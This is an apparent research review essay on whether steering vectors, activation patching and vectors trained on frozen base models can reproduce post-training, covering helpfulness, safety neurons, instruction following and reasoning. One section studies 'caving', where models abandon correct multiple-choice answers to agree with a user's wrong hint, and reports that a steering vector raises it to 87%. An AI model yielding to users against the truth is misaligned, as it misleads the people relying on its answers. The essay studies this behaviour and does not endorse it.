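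In these examples, the edit made answers shorter and more cautious without making them correct. Factual accuracy also barely changed in a separate test, which splits each answer into single claims and counts how many a reference source supports. The supported share was 0.444 for unedited Llama 3.1 8B and 0.436 with AlignEZ, and it changed just as little for a Mistral model. Shorter, more cautious answers are part of what post-training provides, so the edit still made some progress. But the researchers didn't measure how often the edited models ended their turn properly, kept a consistent identity or handled a second question.

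The safety gains were small. On harmful requests, AlignEZ's net win averaged 2.8 points across the four models. With Mistral-Nemo 12B, GPT-4 rated the edited answer better 4% of the time, the original better 3% of the time, and the two tied 93% of the time.

### Measured against post-trained models

The base models that Hewitt and colleagues tested almost never beat lightly fine-tuned versions of themselves, so an edited model could win many comparisons with its unedited base model and still be far from an assistant.

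The revised AlignEZ work includes one comparison with a post-trained model. On 300 prompts, the researchers steered the Llama 3.2 3B base model towards helpfulness, harmlessness and humour at once, and told its post-trained counterpart to be all three. Reward models rated the steered base model higher. This is less surprising than it sounds, because humour is one of the three scores and assistants aren't post-trained mainly to be funny. Reward models also score each answer on its own, and may favour text with the surface features of a good reply. Using GPT-4 as the judge, as in the earlier comparisons, would have been a harder test.

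The original 2024 version did make this comparison, with an older recipe. That recipe used the first singular direction of the helpful answers and found the harmful direction with a small classifier trained on unlabeled activations. On six sets of ordinary helpfulness questions, with versions of Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3, AlignEZ closed an average of 31.6% of the gap to the post-trained model, measured in net wins. *Can Language Models Safeguard Themselves, Instantly and For Free?*, a workshop paper on the same method, found that it closed 17% of the gap on three safety datasets.

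These percentages probably overstate how close the edited models came to the post-trained ones, because a slightly better answer counts the same as a far better one. Suppose a post-trained model beats the base model on 80 questions in 100 and loses on 10, for a net win of 70. An edited model that wins 40 and loses 18 has a net win of 22, or 31% of the gap. If its 40 wins were narrow and the post-trained model's 80 were not, it would have closed much less than 31% of the gap in quality.

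The 2024 version also combined AlignEZ with preference tuning, adding the edit to a Mistral base model that had been tuned on part of a preference dataset. The edit brought a net win of 3.0 points over the tuned model when tuning had used 1% of the data, but only 0.9 points when it had used 25%. The edit seems to provide some of what early preference tuning provides, and to add little after that.

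### Do base models respond to steering as well as post-trained ones?

AlignEZ's gains might be modest because its vectors were poor, or because base models respond weakly to any vector of this kind. Two studies from 2026 test the second explanation by steering base models and their post-trained versions in the same way, though neither study tries to build a whole assistant.

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, extracted a vector for explaining things by analogy. For 600 concepts, Xu took the activations at the end of a request to explain the concept with an analogy, subtracted those for a request to explain it technically, and averaged the differences. Xu repeated this in seven base models and their post-trained versions, and for each model chose the layer where adding the vector worked best. A judge model scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on their analogies, their fluency and whether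 they addressed the question. The harmonic means, which fall sharply if any one score is low, were:

| Model | Steered base model | Steered post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.38 | 3.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.36 | 3.90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.88 | 3.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.35 | 3.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.57 | 3.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.05 | 3.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.67 | 3.20 |

Xu concludes that the direction exists in every base model, and that its effect on behaviour grows with the amount of instruction data in the model's training. Gemma 2's pretraining contained none, while Qwen 2.5's included a good deal. If Xu is right, a vector from a base model trained without instruction data will have little effect, and the base models most open to editing have already had some assistant training.

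The scores don't support all of those conclusions. The Gemma base models got about 1.2 out of 5 for addressing the question, whatever the vector did, so even perfect marks for analogies and fluency would have given them a harmonic mean of only 2.4. Xu acknowledges that the experiment can't fully distinguish a direction that has no effect from a model that doesn't follow instructions. At the other end of the table, the steered Qwen 2.5 14B base model scored 3.05, but its post-trained version scored 2.98 without steering on a separate set of prompts, so the base model may simply have been giving competent plain explanations.

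Xu also measures KL divergence, which tracks how much the vector changes the model's next-token probabilities. It stayed at or below 0.018 at every layer in the Gemma 2 9B base model and reached about 0.094 in the post-trained version, which suggests that the vector has less effect on the base model. But the value was only 0.004 in post-trained Qwen 2.5 32B, and Xu takes this to mean that the model was already using the direction. A low value can't be evidence both that a direction is disconnected and that it is fully connected. Llama 3.1 also fits the explanation poorly. Xu lists both its pretraining and Gemma 2's as containing no instruction data, yet its base model scored well above all three Gemma base models.

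Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied the narrower choice of which tool to call. A model calls a tool, such as a weather service or a calendar, by writing its name in a fixed format. For each tool, the researchers averaged the activations at the end of two or three requests that need it. Comparing a new request's activation with these averages identified the right tool for 61% to 82% of requests in four base models, but the same models wrote a correct call only 2% to 10% of the time. The post-trained versions that the researchers tested wrote a correct call at least 90% of the time.

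The tool may be readable from the activations for reasons that have little to do with a plan to call it. A small text encoder that saw only the request identified the tool 81% of the time. The Gemma base models still wrote calls poorly when given the opening of the answer format. The base version of Qwen 3 4B wrote calls well with or without that opening, which fits the doubts about whether Qwen's base models are purely base models.

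Steering worked better than unaided generation. The researchers subtracted one tool's average from another's and added 0.7 times the difference at the last layer, to switch the model from the first tool to the second. These are the percentages of switches that succeeded on a list of 15 tools, where a random choice would succeed 12% of the time:

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 48% | 83% |
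| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 81% |

On tools from an airline benchmark, the Gemma 3 27B base model even did better than its post-trained version, with 97% against 77%. So base models can respond to steering, and the larger ones may respond nearly as well as post-trained models. But the vector only had to change the next token in this task, because the prompt already contained the answer up to the start of the tool's name, and the researchers counted a switch as successful if the name started correctly. An assistant vector would have to make the model start an answer, stay on the question for several hundred tokens and then stop.

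How researchers extract the vector may matter as much as which model they steer. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) applied the same edit to three post-trained models and varied only the activations used to build the vector. Text that already showed the behaviour wasn't enough to make a good vector. The strongest vectors came from activations recorded when the model was about to produce or continue the behaviour.

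Such moments are hard to find in a base model. After a request to explain something with an analogy, a post-trained model is about to give one, but a base model may be about to write a second request, or the rest of a web page. This could partly explain why Xu's vectors were weak in the Gemma base models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only continuations in which the base model had shown the trait, and their vectors did steer a base model. AlignEZ also uses the base model's own answers, but it filters out pairs that are too similar and doesn't check whether the helpful answer is good. A stricter filter would be easy to try, but the vector would still capture only assistant behaviour that the base model produces unaided. Gradient descent on a frozen base model can search for directions that no such sample contains.

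## Can activations taken from a post-trained model carry its behaviour over?

Because a base model rarely shows the desired behaviour, researchers can record activations in its post-trained version, which shows it routinely, and put them into the base model.

Using a post-trained model as the donor breaks the strict conditions, but the experiments still help show the limits of editing. If a base model doesn't behave like an assistant even with the donor's activations, vectors extracted from the base model itself are unlikely to do better.

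### Two models running side by side

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, tried to restore a model's safety training by copying the activations of a small share of its neurons. They define a neuron as one coordinate of the vector inside an MLP, just before the MLP writes its result to the residual stream. Llama 2 7B has 352,256 neurons.

The researchers themselves post-trained the base versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They first fine-tuned each model on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO) to pairs of more and less harmful responses. This gave them three versions of each model: base, fine-tuned and aligned.

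To find the neurons that DPO had affected most, they had the fine-tuned model respond to 200 prompts, and then ran both the fine-tuned and the aligned model over the same prompts and responses. Each neuron's change score is the root mean square of the difference between its activations in the two models:

change score = √( mean of (a_fine-tuned − a_aligned)² over all response tokens )

If a neuron's activation differs by 0.2 on one token in four and not on the others, its change score is √(0.04 / 4) = 0.1. Few neurons changed that much, with fewer than 900 scoring above 0.1 in Llama 2.

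Ordinary activation patching measures the effect on a single next token, but whether a response is harmful depends on many tokens. Chen and colleagues' version, dynamic activation patching, repeats the patch for every token of the response:

1. The aligned model reads the prompt and the response so far, and the researchers store its activations at the chosen neurons.
2. The base model reads the same text. The stored values replace its own activations at the chosen neurons, and it computes everything else itself.
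3. The base model's most probable next token joins the response, and the process starts again.

The researchers added neurons in order of change score, and safety improved gradually. With about 20,000 neurons, the patched fine-tuned models recovered over 90% of the aligned models' safety, so the researchers used that number in the other experiments. That is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma.

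They measured safety with a separate network that gives each response a cost, where lower means safer. These are the average costs on 200 questions from BeaverTails, a set of questions that invite harmful answers:

| Model | Patched version | Cost before | Cost after | Aligned model's cost | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Base | 2.2 | −7.2 | −11.8 | 67% |
| | Fine-tuned | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
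| Mistral 7B | Base | −1.6 | −9.4 | −13.5 | 66% |
| | Fine-tuned | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma 7B | Base | 1.1 | −8.1 | −13.6 | 63% |
| | Fine-tuned | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

The patch closed about two thirds of the gap for each base model and nearly all of it for two of the fine-tuned models. The better-known claim from this work, that about 5% of the neurons restore 90% of the safety, applies to the fine-tuned models. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, a later version of the paper, reports that over 90% of the safety is restored.

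Part of the shortfall in the base models may come from how the researchers chose the neurons. The change score compares the fine-tuned model with the aligned one, so it misses neurons that supervised fine-tuning changed but DPO did not, and a base model lacks those changes too. Chen and colleagues found that patching worked best when they compared the aligned model with the same model they were going to patch, so patching 20,000 neurons in Llama 2 could probably achieve more than 67%.

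Results varied more on other sets of harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard set, the patched Mistral base model was safer than the aligned model (−7.7 against −6.1, where lower is safer), but for Gemma the patch closed only 46% of the gap between the base and aligned models.

The control experiments support the choice of neurons. Patching 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect on safety. Neurons quickly became less useful further down the ranking. When the researchers repeated the post-training with five random seeds, the sets of chosen neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

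A low cost score doesn't show that a base model has become an assistant, because a reply that wanders off into harmless chatter also counts as safe. The researchers checked general ability using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better). Patching raised the Llama 2 base model's perplexity from 5.1 to 5.6, about the same as the aligned model's 5.5. That rules out serious damage, but it doesn't show that the patched model answers questions.

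Copying safety alone may also make a model less helpful. Chen and colleagues ran DPO separately for harmlessness and for helpfulness, and found that both mostly affected the same neurons. They then replaced the harmless Llama 2 model's activations at about 15,000 shared neurons with those of the helpful one. Its helpfulness score rose by 9.3, but its cost score, where higher means less safe, also rose by 9.7. The opposite patch lowered the helpful model's cost score by 12.9 and its helpfulness by 3.5. The donor therefore has to be both helpful and harmless already, because separate patches would set the same neurons to different values.

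### A training method that suits the patch

In this experiment, Chen and colleagues post-trained the model with (IA)³, an unusual choice that made patching easier. (IA)³ leaves every weight matrix unchanged and learns one multiplier for each neuron's activation, so it trains about 0.005% as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

Every difference between the base model and the aligned model therefore passes through the MLP neurons. Replacing all the neurons' activations would turn the base model into the aligned one exactly, so the experiment measures only how few replacements are enough. Chen and colleagues also conclude that pretrained models already contain the safety neurons, but their method can only rescale existing neurons, so it could hardly have led to any other conclusion.

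Ordinary fine-tuning changes the attention steps as well, and it can change what a neuron's activation does in later layers. Chen and colleagues say they don't know how this would affect their neurons.

Other research suggests that the effects of DPO are spread widely. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues found that DPO made four models less toxic mostly through shifts across all the MLP neurons. Damping a few neurons that promote toxic words, which was an earlier explanation, accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the effect.

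The two results can be reconciled. Chen and colleagues used a large set of twenty thousand neurons, chosen by how much each one changed, regardless of what it represents. They found that the top neurons in Llama 2 promote conjunctions, closing brackets and words related to food, but no words related to safety. Post-training seems to make a model safer through many small adjustments, most of which have no obvious meaning on their own. A single steering vector would have to reproduce their combined effect.

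### Instructions from the post-trained model

A steering vector is a much smaller edit than thousands of replacements per token, and researchers need the donor model only once, to extract the vector. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) extracted vectors for specific instructions, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format), in lowercase or in Hindi. They paired a request such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same request plus the instruction, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each, and averaged the differences.

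They didn't use one fixed strength for the format instructions. The edit moves each activation to the level that is typical when the instruction is present:

h ← h + (z̄ − h·u) u

Here u is the extracted vector scaled to length 1, and z̄ is the average component along u for prompts that contain the instruction. In the two-coordinate toy model, direct answers have an average component of 7.8 along (0.6, 0.8). The activation (2, 1) has a component of 2, so the edit adds 5.8 along that direction and gives about (5.5, 5.6). An activation whose component is already 7.8 is unchanged, which prevents the overshooting that a large fixed strength can cause.

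Stolfo and colleagues ran most of their experiments on post-trained models. When the prompt didn't mention the instruction, those models followed it by accident about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. They then steered the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, first with vectors from the base model itself and separately with vectors from its post-trained version.

The post-trained models' vectors improved compliance in both base models, whether or not the prompt contained the instruction. In the 2B model they worked better than the base model's own vectors, but the researchers report no such advantage at 9B. A vector for brevity from the post-trained 9B model also shortened the base model's answers, and shortened them further at higher strengths.

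The result for the smaller model fits the finding that the best vectors come from moments when a model is about to produce the behaviour, since a base model has fewer such moments. Stolfo and colleagues suspect the same problem and suggest discarding activations from prompts where the model goes on to ignore the instruction.

These vectors cover a narrow part of what an assistant does. Some of them seem to act quite directly on the choice of words. In one post-trained model, the JSON vector promotes opening brackets and the word "JSON", and the Hindi vector promotes "Indian". Because each vector is an average over many prompts, it also loses whatever varies between them. For example, one instruction asks the model to end with a particular sentence, which is different in each prompt, so the average can't contain the right sentence for any of them.

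When the researchers added vectors extracted from instructions not to use a certain word, the word also became more likely. To suppress it, they had to extract a vector for including the word and subtract that vector. An assistant has to follow many rules about what not to do, so a method that copies the topic of a rule but loses the "not" needs careful checking.

### A bad habit carries over too

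Stolfo and colleagues compared one model's activations on two prompts. Researchers can also give a base model and its post-trained version the same prompts and take the difference between their average activations, which should capture what post-training changed for that kind of prompt.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) did this in *Many Biases, One Circuit* while studying why models abandon correct answers. Their test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as the user saying they think the answer is B when B is wrong. They call it caving when the model then chooses B.

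The two models were the Llama 3.1 8B base model and the version of it that the Allen Institute had fine-tuned on 939,000 examples in the first stage of post-training for Tülu 3. Both read multiple-choice questions in the chat format, without any hints. The vector is the fine-tuned model's average activation minus the base model's, at the last token of the prompt. The researchers added it once, at layer 12 and at that same position, and tested the base model on 120 other questions with hints:

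| Model | Chose the suggested wrong answer | Answered correctly without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 18% | – |
| Base with a random vector of similar length | 17–18% | – |
| Base with the fine-tuning vector | 87% | 40% |
| Fine-tuned model | 78% | 79% |

The steered base model caved at least as often as the fine-tuned one. The rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions on which a post-trained model had already caved, but the comparison with the random vector is still striking.

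The base model probably learned to cave in pretraining, not from the vector. In plain text, without the chat format, it caved on 75% of the questions that it otherwise got right, compared with 58% for Meta's own post-trained version. In the chat format, base models caved less because they barely answered at all. On a similar set of questions, the Llama base model gave the right answer without a hint only 3% of the time. The vector seems to make the base model treat the chat format as a cue to answer, and it then caves as it already did in plain text.

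Answering correctly is a better sign of an assistant than caving to hints. With the vector, accuracy without hints reached only 40%, about half the fine-tuned model's 79%. Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that the vector lacks something found in the weights of the fine-tuned model's first twelve layers. When they copied those weights into the base model, its accuracy on a similar set of questions reached 72%, against 74% for the fine-tuned model.

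The early layers therefore supply nearly everything the later ones need to answer correctly, but the activations they use to do this vary with the question and the position. The steering vector is a single average added at one position, so it reproduces the overall shift towards answering but probably loses the part that depends on the question.

The vector also depends heavily on the kind of prompt it comes from. A vector extracted from general prompts instead of multiple-choice ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the original, but with it the base model caved only 28% of the time. There may be no single vector that captures what fine-tuning did, only different averages for different tasks. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters at one position, so even the successful vector had to change only one token.

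### Reasoning vectors, and a second model to time them

A fixed vector steers the model in the same direction at every token, but an assistant has to do different things at different points in an answer. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built a system that switches between vectors as the text develops. Their paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studies thinking models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

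Their hypothesis was that base models can already perform the separate steps of reasoning, such as checking a result, going back or setting an intermediate goal, and that training mainly teaches a model when to use each step. They tested it by steering a base model with a vector for each kind of step and letting the thinking model choose the moments:

1. The thinking model solves problems, and the researchers average its activations over each sentence. A small sparse autoencoder sorts the sentences into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step.
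2. The base model reads the thinking model's solutions. Wherever the two models would choose different next tokens, the autoencoder assigns a category to the thinking model's activation.
3. Gradient descent finds one vector per category that makes the base model more likely to choose the thinking model's next token at those points. A small network learns how strongly to apply the vector each time.
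4. To solve a new problem, both models read the text so far. If they choose the same next token, it joins the text. If they differ, the autoencoder selects a category from the thinking model's activation, and the base model chooses a token with that category's vector added.

Venhoff and colleagues call the combination a hybrid model. They tested nine pairs of base and thinking models on three sets of mathematics problems. Four thinking models, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) series, had learned through reinforcement learning alone. Four R1-Distill models had learned through supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. QwQ-32B had both kinds of training. These are the percentages of correct answers on MATH500, a set of competition problems:

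| Base model | Thinking model | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill-8B | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% |
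| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across the three problem sets, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for supervised fine-tuning, but that figure appears to include QwQ, and the four R1-Distill pairs alone average about 8%.

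The fairest comparison is between the two 32B thinking models that share a base model and score almost the same. Steering the base model towards the one trained by reinforcement learning raised its score by 21 points, while steering it towards the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions raised it by 5. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while training on another model's solutions also changes the steps themselves. They acknowledge that their method for finding vectors may just work less well for models trained on another model's solutions.

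If their explanation is right, it is a problem for anyone hoping to edit a base model into an assistant, because post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on responses the model did not write. However, greetings and numbered lists are much less foreign to a base model than DeepSeek-R1's long chains of reasoning, so the 8% may be a poor guide to ordinary assistant behaviour.

It is also unclear how much of this the base models had learned from ordinary text. All four reinforcement learning pairs use Qwen 2.5 base models, whose pretraining included instruction data. The one base model from another developer, Llama 3.1 8B, gained almost nothing, but the model it was paired with was trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the nine pairs can't separate the effect of the base model from the effect of the training method.

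### How much does the thinking model give away?

The hybrids for the models trained with reinforcement learning steered only 5% to 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a few vectors, used this rarely, can't contain enough information to determine correct answers token by token.

A rough count makes that argument look weaker. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens and the system steers 30 of them, each with one of 15 vectors. The choice of tokens and vectors could in principle carry about 280 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only about 10. Nothing suggests that the vectors encode the answers, but the count alone doesn't rule out that the thinking model's choices guide the base model to them.

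The researchers got better evidence by removing one part of the system at a time on two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning. The full system closed about 77% of the gap. With a randomly chosen category at each steered token, it closed only 20% to 28%. Random vectors of the same length made the base models perform worse than they did without steering. Steering at random positions also made the 1.5B model worse, but it still closed 28% of the gap for the 32B model.

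The timing of the steering clearly matters, and it comes from the thinking model. In Hewitt and colleagues' chess comparison, this is like a stronger player pointing out each move that needs changing as it comes up. A stricter test would train a small classifier to use the base model's own activations to decide when to steer.

### Copying post-training or replacing it

All of these experiments need a post-trained version of the same base model. Someone who wanted to turn a new base model into an assistant this way would first have to post-train it, and would then already have the assistant. The edits help locate the changes post-training made, but this suggests they can't replace it. Chen and colleagues list the need for an aligned donor model among the limitations of their method.

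The objection is strongest where the donor model has to keep running. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a 128-token response requires copying about 2.6 million values, 20,000 for each token. Only about 352,000 (IA)³ multipliers turned the base model into the aligned one, and they work without a second model. The reasoning hybrids have the same problem, since they use two models and usually do worse than the thinking model alone. They also need gradient descent both to train the thinking model and to find the vectors.

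Fixed vectors are a better option because, once extracted, they can be used without the post-trained model. Researchers have transferred refusal directions to base models, and steering with the Assistant Axis changed how base models describe themselves. The vector that made Llama 3.1 8B give in is 4,096 numbers long, so that many numbers are enough to describe at least that effect of fine-tuning. The difficulty is finding such a vector without fine-tuning a model first.

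Gupta and colleagues provide some evidence that it's possible. They made a second vector from the base model alone by recording its activations on the same questions with and without eight turns of ordinary dialogue before them. Adding this vector at layer 14, with no dialogue in the prompt, raised caving from 18% to 62%. The fine-tuning vector raised it to 88% at the same layer. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.72.

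The base model's own activations on a few example conversations could therefore produce about 60% of the increase. This result covers only one undesirable behaviour, measured by a choice between lettered answers. It would be much more useful to know how much the same vector raises accuracy or makes the model finish its turns. Stolfo and colleagues' results for a 9B model are consistent with this finding, as they did not report an advantage for the post-trained version's vectors over the base model's own.

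The model that supplies the activations may not need much training. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on only 200 general examples, in 50 steps, it caved as often as the version fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. A vector taken from this model would still depend on fine-tuning, but only a small amount.

Locating the changes can also reduce how much of a model needs training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, used their own method to identify safety neurons, then trained only those neurons in base models, without an aligned donor model. In Llama 2 7B, the score for harmful responses fell from about 100 to 5.3. The method uses gradient descent on desired outputs, so it fails the strict test, but it leaves most of the model unchanged.

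## What do steering vectors trained on a frozen base model achieve?

Researchers can also find a steering vector without a donor model, by letting gradient descent search for one. They freeze every weight in a base model, add a vector at each layer, and adjust only the vectors until the model produces the responses they want. If v₁ to v_L are the vectors at the L layers, training makes this loss as small as possible over a set of example conversations:

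loss = − average of log p(next token | text so far, v₁ … v_L)

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, but it adjusts billions of weights instead of some tens of thousands of added numbers.

Training a steering vector relaxes the strict conditions, since it uses gradient descent on desired outputs. It therefore tests whether a suitable edit exists, not whether someone could find that edit by studying the base model's activations. When an extracted vector fails, training can help determine whether the extraction missed a fixed vector that would have worked or no such vector exists.

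### Instruct vectors for Qwen3-4B

The most direct attempt to build a whole assistant this way is the LessWrong experiment in *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*. Its base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, has 36 layers and a residual stream with 2,560 coordinates, so training one vector per layer means training 92,160 numbers. Some runs used three vectors per layer (after the attention step, after the MLP and at the end of the layer), for a total of 276,480 numbers.

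The training conversations came from the supervised fine-tuning data for Tülu 3, with a limit of 256 tokens each. The loss covered the user's words as well as the assistant's. On a consumer graphics card, training took between 15 minutes and about three hours. The researcher did 11 runs:

| Run | Conversations | Passes through the data | Vectors per layer | Penalty on long vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
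| 1 | 5,000 | 3 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 3 | 1 | Length fixed at 1 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 3 | 1 | 0.0008 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 3 | 1 | Length fixed at 1 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 3 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 1,250 | 3 | 3 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 20,000 | 3 | 3 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 20,000, shuffled | 3 | 3 | 0.002 |
| 9 | 100 | 3 | 3 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 100 | 15 | 3 | 0.002 |
| 11 | 1,250 | 5 | 3 | 0.0000001 |

Runs 4 and 11 produced gibberish, so the researcher didn't grade them. Run 11 started from much larger vectors than the others and had almost no penalty to shrink them.

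The vectors that worked were tiny compared with the model's activations, which had lengths of roughly 400 to 1,000. The vectors' lengths typically started at about 0.5 in the early layers and decreased in later ones. Even if all 36 vectors pointed the same way, they would add at most 18 to the residual stream, or 2% to 5% of its length. By comparison, Moskvoretskii and colleagues added persona vectors at a single layer that were a tenth as long as a typical activation.

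The test had 25 short conversations. In one, the user asked for the capital of France, then for more about its history, then for its current population. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, graded the replies for instruction following, helpfulness, coherence and proper turn endings.

The best vectors scored close to Qwen's own post-trained 4B model. The steered model consistently referred to itself as an AI assistant. Its main weakness was failing to end its turn, though it ended its turn much more often than the unedited base model. Three vectors per layer scored higher than one. Very little data was enough: run 10 used only 100 conversations and scored at least as high as run 6. However, the researcher generally found run 6 better in use and advises some caution about the scores.

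More data made the turn endings worse. The researcher suspects that the vectors were partly fitting the user's messages, which are harder to predict than the assistant's. The 256-token limit may also have contributed, because replies that run past it are cut off, so the vectors aren't trained on their endings.

The same limit could help explain why the model, using run 6's vectors scaled up by 1.5, typically began to write the user's turns after six to eight exchanges. It failed sooner when the user kept making similar requests, such as one sum after another. The researcher chose not to use a script that stops the text whenever a new user line appears, because it would have hidden the problem.

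When the vectors were scaled to three times their trained length, the model tended to answer in Spanish, and beyond about four times it ended its turn immediately. When they were reversed, it still produced conversational text but rarely ended its turn properly. Much of the conversational ability therefore probably came from the base model and the dialogue format, with the vectors mainly helping the model end its turn. That fits the doubts about how much instruction data Qwen's base models have already seen.

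The researcher didn't test harmlessness or compare the vectors with a one-line prompt describing an assistant, which might have closed some of the same gap.

### How much of fine-tuning is the same for every input?

Fine-tuning can change a model's activations differently for each input, while a fixed vector makes the same change every time. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, measured how much is lost when the change can't vary. They ran each model before and after adaptation on the same inputs, and split the change in its activations into two parts:

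F(x) = h_adapted(x) − h_original(x) = F̄ + F̃(x)

F̄ is the average change over all inputs, which is the shared part. F̃(x) is whatever remains for the particular input x.

Suppose fine-tuning changed the toy model's activations by (3, 2), (3, 4) and (3, 6) on its three questions. The shared part is the average change, (3, 4), and the input-specific parts are the remainders, (0, −2), (0, 0) and (0, 2). The shared part has a squared length of 25, which is 90% of the whole change's average squared length of 27.7.

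Most of the experiments used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small trained matrix ΔW to each weight matrix. LoRA builds ΔW as the product of two thin matrices, so it has far fewer numbers to train than the original. If z(x) is the vector that enters a weight matrix, and μ is the average of z(x) over many inputs, then LoRA adds:

ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ)

The term ΔW μ is a constant vector, so the researchers could keep it and drop the rest, or do the opposite.

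They tested 18 models on 17 tasks with labelled answers, such as science questions and sorting news articles by topic, and on nine behaviours. Four of the behaviours were traits: answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic or in bullet points. Three were transformations of the input, such as copying it or returning its last word. The other two were arbitrary rules, a letter cipher and a lookup table, which no model could know in advance. These are the shares of LoRA's improvement that survived:

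| | Shared part only | Input-specific part only |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Arbitrary rules | 74% | 26% |

The shared part alone keeps most of the improvement, but on the tasks it isn't strictly necessary, because the input-specific part alone also keeps more than half. The result is weakest for the arbitrary rules, and the lookup table alone keeps only 64%.

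Gröger and colleagues also report that the change for each input points almost the same way as the shared part, with a cosine of 0.91 on the tasks. But a LoRA with random weights gave 0.84. The large component that activations share inflates this cosine, as it did for the character vectors. Removing one part and measuring what still works gives much better evidence.

They then trained the constant vectors directly, one per layer, and added them at every token position. They call this a shift adapter. The average accuracies on the 17 tasks were:

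| | Unadapted | Shift adapter | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 models | 0.620 | 0.746 | 0.745 | 0.718 |
| The 3 base models | 0.592 | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.707 |

For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the shift adapter has about 43,000 trained parameters and LoRA has 9.2 million. Full fine-tuning did worse than either, perhaps more because the training was short than because the method is limited.

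### From one task to a whole assistant

Only three of the 18 models were base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Their results were about as good as the others', but the tasks measure little of what makes a model an assistant, since most require choosing one answer from a short list. Scores improved most where a model had to learn which labels to use, as in assigning articles to encyclopedia topics (from 0.51 to 0.99), and only slightly on medical exam questions (from 0.51 to 0.54).

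Before any adaptation, the base version of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute, scored 0.62 on these tasks, and the post-trained version scored 0.63. If post-training barely changes the score, a steering vector that matches LoRA on these tasks can't be taken as evidence that the vector reproduces the effects of post-training.

Each vector also helped with only one task, raising accuracy on it by 12.4 points on average and changing accuracy on the other 16 by −0.4 points, the same as a random vector of equal length. When Gröger and colleagues averaged the vectors for different behaviours, the steered model scored below the unadapted one. An assistant needs one set of vectors that works for every request. The Qwen3 experiment suggests that training on all kinds of request at once might produce such a set, but combining separate vectors doesn't seem to.

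Vectors for different traits may also lie close together. The researchers could rotate a trained vector by up to 34 degrees in a random direction before it lost more than 10% of its effect, but by only 13 degrees towards another trait's vector. The vector also stayed within that 10% loss only when its length was between 0.80 and 1.34 times the trained length.

A base model seems to need steering throughout its reply, whereas a post-trained model can apparently be steered while it reads the prompt and keep to that behaviour as it writes. Over six generative tasks and behaviours, LoRA on post-trained models kept 83% of its improvement when it was active only while the model read the prompt, and 12% when it was active only while the model wrote. For the pirate trait, the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B kept 76% and 81% with the change active only during writing, and almost nothing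 with it active only during reading. In the reading-only case, the first word of the reply came out right, and the model then returned to its usual style.

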